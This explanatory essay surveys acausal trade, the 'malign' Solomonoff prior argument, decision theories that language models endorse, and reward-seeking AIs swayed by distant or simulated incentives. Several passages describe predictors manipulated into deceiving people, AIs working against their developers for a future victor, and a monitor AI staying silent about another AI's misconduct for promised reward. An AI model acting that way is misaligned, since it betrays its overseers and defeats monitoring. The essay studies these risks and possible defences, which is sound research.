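| The same as its own (correct) | 91% | More than 100 planets | More than 1,000 planets |
| 100 times its own (mistaken) | 99.9% | More than 1 planet | More than 10 planets |

If the AI's weights are correct, the civilisation gives away more planets than it gains, so the trade makes sense only if the civilisation especially wants what the AI has, as people want Earth. If the AI makes the mistake, the civilisation can get 1,000 planets for little more than 10. An LDT agent with the same mistaken weights would lose its planets too, because it could know that it was real and still overvalue what it was getting in the other universe.

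### Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior

An AI might make this kind of mistake if it judges hypotheses by their simplicity. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised rule for doing this, and the AIXI agent in Nelson's example uses a version of it. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of bits. A program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and a string's probability is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it.

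The prediction for the bit after 0101 depends on the weight of the programs that continue with 0 relative to those that continue with 1. If the only candidates were a 20-bit program that continues with 0 and a 25-bit program that continues with 1, the first would have 32 times the weight, so the next bit would be 0 with about 97% probability.

The rule is attractive mainly because its predictions become accurate after enough observations from any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states this property formally. However, no computer can calculate the prior itself. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) notes that the prior's weights also depend on the choice of programming language, although predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate.

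The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside the simulated worlds it considers could manipulate its predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might come to depend on such predictions. They give a predictor bits from a sensor and ask for the next ones, which will come from a person who has spent a year thinking in a sealed room. They then use the answer to make an important decision. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) sets it out, Christiano's argument goes roughly as follows:

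1. One program that fits the sensor's bits simulates our universe and reads off the sensor.
2. Another program simulates a universe with simpler laws and reads off some location there.
3. If intelligent life evolves in that universe, its inhabitants may realise that such programs affect predictions elsewhere. They can simulate Earth and write the sensor's bits in the location that the program reads.
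4. The second program then predicts the sensor as well as the first. If it is also as short, it has as much weight.
5. When people face an important decision, the inhabitants write whatever bits will lead people to do what they want.

A program that predicts correctly and then starts to deceive doesn't have to be longer than one that always predicts correctly. The deception follows from the goals of the agents who evolve inside the program, so nobody has to write it in.

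Mark Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough to specify a suitable universe, with 6 for the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a simple grid world that can produce complex behaviour), 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the location to read.

The inhabitants also have an advantage over a program that simulates our universe directly. That program must single out one sensor among all the stars and dust clouds it could read from, whereas the inhabitants care only about places where someone is using the prior to make a decision. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of between a million and a billion by concentrating on universes whose version of the prior favours them, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions. Together these make up for 30 to 40 bits of program length, but 16 bytes is 128 bits. The argument therefore works only if the advantage is larger than Xu guesses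 or the inhabitants' universe takes even fewer bits to describe. Wyeth finds it unclear whether describing the other universe takes more bits than singling out a decision-maker in ours.

In Wei Dai's version, both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. A program for a simulated Earth then need not be much longer than one for the real Earth, and the other civilisation could run a trillion simulations. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations would have a trillion times the weight of one, because singling out one of them can take about 40 bits, which would cancel the advantage.

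### Matolcsi's simpler version

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, published in November 2024, Matolcsi argues that the danger does not depend on program lengths. He imagines people asking an honest predictor, the Oracle, whether their president will approve in ten years of the decision to go to war with neighbouring aliens, or of the decision to give in to the aliens' territorial demands. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better.

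The Oracle reasons that many civilisations could simulate it at this moment with few resources, without simulating anyone else, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. These simulators would show it a disappointed president if it had favoured war and a satisfied one if it had favoured giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, and the real humans lose their territory. A farmer on the border has good evidence that he is not in a simulation of the Oracle alone, because he can tell that he exists, but the Oracle has no such evidence.

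Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability and ignore how much depended on the answer. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real decision, so the Oracle is 99.9999% sure that it is simulated. If the real decision affects 10 million planets and each simulation contains the equivalent of one planet, ten times as much depends on the real decision as on all the simulated ones together, so people should want advice that is right for the real world.

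Simulators could still sway someone who compares expected values by offering enough resources in their own universe. Matolcsi considers this a fair deal and wants people to make such deals without being tricked as the Oracle was. But one of his readers pointed out that comparing expected values also requires a prior over universes. The AI that gave up 1,000 planets for little more than one was already comparing expected values, and it lost them because it gave the universes the wrong weights.

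### Whether distant simulators could succeed

The AI might correct its mistaken weights through experience. The simulators must intervene eventually, so each important decision that passes without an intervention is evidence that the AI isn't simulated. Suppose it starts 99.9% sure that it is simulated, and thinks simulators would have a 50% chance of revealing themselves at each important decision. After ten decisions without an intervention, its confidence would fall to about 50%. Wyeth expects a predictor to learn this way, though perhaps only after many years. Dai answers that the simulators could keep abandoning old simulations and starting new ones that match everything the real agent has seen so far. The AI might also hand over its planets at the first decision, before it had learned anything.

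Threats could remain credible for longer than promises. An AI that complies in exchange for a promised reward and doesn't get it learns that something was wrong, but one that gives in to a threat never finds out whether the simulators would have punished it.

Many simulators might also want incompatible things, so their influence cancels out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with complexity that one simple universe could dominate any particular decision. If a hundred equally influential civilisations wanted different outcomes, each could try to influence the decision with 1% probability. Matolcsi suggests that all simulators would benefit if people handed power to an AI that worked out what simulators want and served those values. One critic answers that people cannot know simulators' values, because being in a simulation is equally good evidence for almost any of them. Matolcsi admits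 that his reasoning is speculative but expects a superintelligence to learn at least something about the distribution of these values.

The simulators also need enough computing power. *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (nostalgebraist 2024) doubts that they could predict the prior well enough to control it if using it takes so much computation. A commenter replied that such gaps in efficiency are common, because fast and slow algorithms can solve the same problem. The inhabitants also would not know which location a program reads. According to a defence in *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”*, they could control only a tiny fraction of the possible locations, but the fraction that match what a particular camera on Earth sees is also tiny.

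Even a civilisation that can simulate the AI needs a reason to do so and to keep its side of the deal. A CDT civilisation would not run the simulations. An EDT civilisation that cares about the AI's universe might run them, but like Matolcsi's survivors, it may have little reason left to keep the deal once it has seen the simulated AIs obey. The AI will expect such a civilisation to default unless the civilisation is updateless or has bound itself in advance. Manipulating a predictor avoids the problem of default, because the simulators owe the predictor nothing.

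Wyeth guesses the prior is probably not malign in practice. In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy expects a similar danger for any powerful AI that favours simple explanations, can reason about other civilisations, and judges hypotheses by how well they explain its own observations. Such an AI must explain why it is this particular observer, and the simplest explanation might be that it is in a simulation centred on it. A reader replied that he could not imagine being more than 95% confident in such an argument. But an agent that compares expected values might obey with much less confidence if the reward were large enough.

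### Agents that ignore distant offers

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) discusses how distant incentives might affect AIs that care mainly about scoring well in training. Such AIs are easy to satisfy, so whoever ends up in power could easily reward them later for their help, or simulate them and reward the copies. An AI might then work against its developers without ever hearing from the party it was helping. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain.

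Developers could convince the AI that they will remain in control, but if this is false, its strategic advice will get worse. They could also train it to respond only to incentives they provide, or reject its output when its reasoning mentions incentives from anyone else. If this worked, the AI would also ignore rewards from human survivors in other branches. Humanity would need those rewards only if the AI took over anyway.

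Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* (2015) proposes changing what an AI values. He was interested in safety schemes that set AIs against each other, which would fail if the AIs traded acausally. In his example, one AI values paperclips and another values staples. Each can make one of the items it values or ten of the items the other values. Because they reason identically, both make the items the other values, and each gets ten of the items it values.

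Armstrong then subtracts from each AI's score the number of items that would have existed if it had never been switched on. Let X be the nearly certain event that switches on the paperclip AI. If p is the number of paperclips, the new score is p − E(p | not X). The staple AI cannot tell whether X has happened, so it would make its ten paperclips in either case:

| | Paperclips | Paperclips without X | New score |
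|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both AIs now defect, which leaves each with one item instead of ten. But the barrier fails if the partner can check whether the AI exists and makes nothing for one that was never switched on, because there is then nothing to subtract. Simulators can check whether their own copies exist, so Armstrong's barrier does not protect an AI from the kind of offer that works on CDT agents. The barrier would allow Matolcsi's rewards for simulated AIs but prevent a deal in which human survivors predict an AI's conduct without running it. Armstrong suggests that a refined version might allow some trades and block others.

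Another idea is to design a decision theory that never considers simulations or predictions. An agent that was certain it lived on an original planet would ignore hostile simulators, but it would also ignore Matolcsi's survivors. Giving an AI such a specific belief might be about as hard as aligning it. Having the agent plan only for the most probable world would not be enough, because it might think it was most probably in a simulation.

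A reader of Wyeth's essay proposed that an agent should refuse to obey anyone who would simulate it only to control it. Simulators who foresaw this would gain nothing by simulating it, so the agent would probably be real. Another reader objected that an agent has to reason from its beliefs and cannot just decide to act independently of them. If its model of the world predicts disaster unless it obeys, a different decision theory may not help.

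The policy of refusal requires an agent to disregard its present belief that it is probably simulated, so the agent must be updateless. The policy also relies on the theory of logical dependence, which nobody has worked out yet. Without exceptions, the policy would rule out Matolcsi's scheme, since his survivors also run simulations to influence AIs. An agent could make an exception for offers that leave it better off than if nobody had simulated it. This would allow the human offer, but it would not protect an AI with mistaken weights, which would believe that it gained by giving up 1,000 planets.

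## Which decision theories language models endorse and act on

Each agent in these bargains is assumed to follow a particular decision theory, but nobody programs one into language models, the most capable AIs today. Their habits of reasoning come from human writing and later training. Someone who wanted to trade with such a model would need to know which theory it endorses in conversation, whether it cooperates with a copy of itself, and whether it gives something up after learning that it will get nothing in return. Researchers have tested the first two but have barely tested the third, which is what the initiator of a trade has to do.

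### What models endorse in conversation

Researchers measure these attitudes with DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. It grew out of a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, which test how well a model reasons. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. An answer can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither.

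More capable models tend to favour EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues first found this trend, and Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* finds that the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem, while the most common answer among philosophers in a 2020 survey was to take both, at about 39%. Models may favour one-boxing because the people who rate their answers during training prefer views that sound thoughtful and cooperative. It might also be that whatever makes a model a one-boxer improves its answers to other questions, or that one-boxing is correct.

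A model can know the usual answer to a famous puzzle without applying the same reasoning elsewhere. The major models say they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem. But Emery Cooper, one of the benchmark's authors, found that Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a disguised version of the problem. Functional decision theory recommends smoking in that version, and so does EDT if the agent has already learned about its genes from its urge to smoke, so that smoking gives it no further evidence about them. Cooper counted 13 questions on which EDT, updateless EDT and functional decision theory all agree but Opus chose differently.

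Some of the questions are also poor tests of attitude. In one that Cooper describes in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and Opus had to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus said no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could also give it. Cooper found 16 partly non-EDT answers of this kind, so the raw score probably understates how far Opus agrees with EDT.

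### Training a model to defect against its copies

Training can change these attitudes. In an August 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 games against copies of itself. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well.

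In one game, two market stalls must each keep the standard price or cut it. Each gets 1 point if both keep it and nothing if both cut it. If only one cuts it, that stall gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Other games are harder to recognise as dilemmas. In one, each copy writes a haiku, and the scores depend on which of the two poems mention a river.

The model answered each game 16 times, and the researchers graded each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. With the market-stall payoffs, the grades are these:

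| Answers that cooperate | Grade of each cooperator | Grade of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, a defector scores about 1.13 points more than a cooperator. Training therefore pushes the model towards defection at every stage, and its average score falls from 1 towards 0. The grading rule compares answers within a group while holding the rest of the group fixed, as a CDT agent does when it takes its twin's choice as given. An EDT agent would compare the first row with the last, which the rule never does.

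In some of the games, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2. Copies that each cooperate with probability p then average 9p − 8p² points. This average is highest when p is 9/16, which gives each copy about 2.5 points, compared with 1 if they always cooperated. In these games it would therefore make sense for even an EDT agent to defect sometimes, but the grading rule pushes the model to defect every time.

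The model's reasoning changed along with its choices. At the start of training, it reasoned that slashing the price was better whatever the other stall did, but then that an identical copy would reach the same conclusion, so it held its price. After 70 training steps, it still noted that the other stall was a copy, but for that reason expected both to slash their prices.

The effect carried over to abstract questions. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the questions on which the model had previously sided with EDT alone. When the model didn't choose CDT in open-ended questioning, it mostly preferred functional or updateless decision theory to EDT. When asked, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol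 each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Fable often added that it liked this family of theories in general.

How firmly Kimi held its new view depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational; afterwards, it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no every time, before and after training. In its reasoning, it persuaded itself that cooperation is rational after all. A model's endorsement of a view in one conversation is therefore weak evidence that it will endorse that view in the next.

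The researchers claim only to have shown that this effect is possible. They chose a simple game and a grading rule that made the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games exactly like these. Ordinary training with several AIs might push models the same way, probably more weakly and less consistently, but perhaps over far more training. Developers might also override this effect by training for the attitudes they want. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is in commercial models.

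### Cooperating with similar models

Kundu and colleagues studied how nine models play the prisoner's dilemma when they are told how similar they are to the other player. They gave each model a similarity between 0 and 100 percent and collected 10 decisions at each level. At first, these percentages were not based on any measurement.

| Model | No mention of similarity | As the stated similarity rises |
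|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Defect | Switch abruptly to full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Defect | Move gradually to full cooperation |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Defects | Reaches full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less, and finally never |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Defects | Defects even at 100% |
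| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both choices | Cooperates slightly more often |

The cooperating models' reasoning was mostly self-interested. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning behind each choice, which consistently showed concern for the player's own payoff and almost never for the players' joint welfare. When the players were highly similar, up to 96% of the transcripts also contained the argument that players who reason alike will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent it could not influence, so it defected as a CDT agent would.

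How similar a partner must be before a model should cooperate depends on what the model thinks a dissimilar partner would do. The models usually assumed that a partner who did not copy them would defect. With Critch's payoffs and similarity s, cooperating is worth 2s points and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that such a partner would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75%, as in the earlier calculation for imperfect copies.

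Kundu and colleagues build the first assumption into a new kind of equilibrium. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. When b is 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for them all. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above one half. The same threshold holds in a public goods game with more than two players, but the models were much worse at cooperating in that game.

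More seriously, the models accepted meaningless similarity scores. The researchers told them that the score measured agreement on a particular test, and the choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma usually recognised these scores as noise, but at a stated similarity of 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless number is easy to exploit, as are the captors who release Soares's paperclip maximiser on a guess.

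When similarity was measured, how often the models cooperated depended on the method. When scores came from agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models defected almost every time. When scores came from moral or personality questions, they mostly cooperated and got about 72% of the gains from full cooperation. When the models read one another's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores even where their exam answers differed widely. This made cooperation more common, but the scores depended more on which model was judging than on which model was being judged.

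### Paying when the outcome is already known

A model that cooperates with its copies may still refuse to pay Omega. In both experiments, the players chose before learning what their partner had done, so an updateful EDT agent would also have cooperated. DTBench scores don't distinguish updateful from updateless views either. Among the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, Cooper found only two where updateful EDT disagrees with updateless EDT and functional decision theory. The model's departures from EDT on those two might indicate updateless views, but two answers are very little evidence.

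Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol endorse a decision theory that recommends paying Omega, but that doesn't mean they would pay. The case of the disguised smoking lesion is a reason not to assume that a model acts on the theory it endorses.

Language models are well suited to this test in one respect, because an experimenter can actually predict their choices. The experimenter could tell a model many times that the coin had landed tails, record how often it paid, and base the reward after heads on that record. But the model would need something to lose, and imaginary dollars may not count. It would also have good reason to suspect that it was in one of the experimenter's trial runs, where even a CDT agent might pay. The experimenter would have to rule out this suspicion before taking payment as evidence that a model is updateless.

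The grading rule in the Kimi experiment would also teach a model to refuse to pay Omega. When the model is told the coin landed tails, answers that pay lose $100 and answers that refuse lose nothing, so training reinforces refusal. When it is told the coin landed heads, every answer gets the same reward, because the reward depends on what the model does after tails, so training on heads does nothing to offset this. To train an updateless model, developers would have to grade its answers to heads and tails together.

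### AIs that care only about reward

Training might also produce an AI that cares about reward itself, the score that training assigns to its behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* counts such motivations as one of three broad families that training could favour, because an AI that aims for a high score tends to behave in ways that training reinforces. In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), Redwood's Alex Mallen asks whether distant parties could sway such an AI with the kind of later or simulated rewards described above.

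An AI could conclude that its reward probably comes from a party that is unlikely to win. Suppose it thinks its developers have a 90% chance of staying in control and would then run 10 simulations of it, while a rival has a 10% chance of taking over and would then run 1,000. For each real AI, there are on average 9 simulations run by the developers and 100 run by the rival. If the AI can't tell whether it is real or in one of these simulations, it should be about 91% confident that the rival controls its reward.

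The number of simulations matters here because the AI cares only about the reward it will receive itself. A paperclip maximiser values a planet equally wherever it is, so the number did not matter in that case.

According to Redwood Research, the temptation would be greatest when the AI does or monitors high-stakes work, because many parties would want to influence it. Models may also grow suspicious of such situations after learning to recognise tests. An AI that monitors another AI normally has no reason to cover up the other's misconduct, because it is rewarded for reporting it. But it might stay silent if it expected the other AI to take over and reward its silence.

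The party that promises the reward still faces the initiator's problem, because it would have to hand over the reward after it had already won. It would give up little, which makes an earlier commitment easier to keep, but it would still need a reason to keep it.

How far ahead the AI cares about reward also matters. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Anders considers it most likely that training will produce AIs that want reward only during the current episode, meaning the task or conversation they are being graded on. Such an AI would ignore rewards promised for after the episode, but a simulator could still influence it by rewarding it within a simulated episode. Anders thinks it moderately likely that AIs will instead want reward beyond the episode and protect that goal during training.

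*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how an agent that cares only about its current episode might still reward the previous episode's agent. It can press one button to end the game and get 1 point, or another to lose 1 point and give the previous agent 10. Since it already exists, it seems to do better by ending the game. But it might be in a simulation that the previous agent is running to decide whether to let it exist, which would give it a reason to press the second button. If every agent in a long series pressed the second button, each would end up with 9 points.

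To make an AI follow only its developers' incentives, Redwood Research suggests training copies in situations that look identical, with different people designing the rewards, and releasing only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. Before relying on this, developers would want to know whether their model seeks reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) proposes testing this by giving a model contrasting beliefs and comparing how it behaves. Researchers could extend the method to distant incentives by varying what a model believes about who will hold power later and what they will reward.
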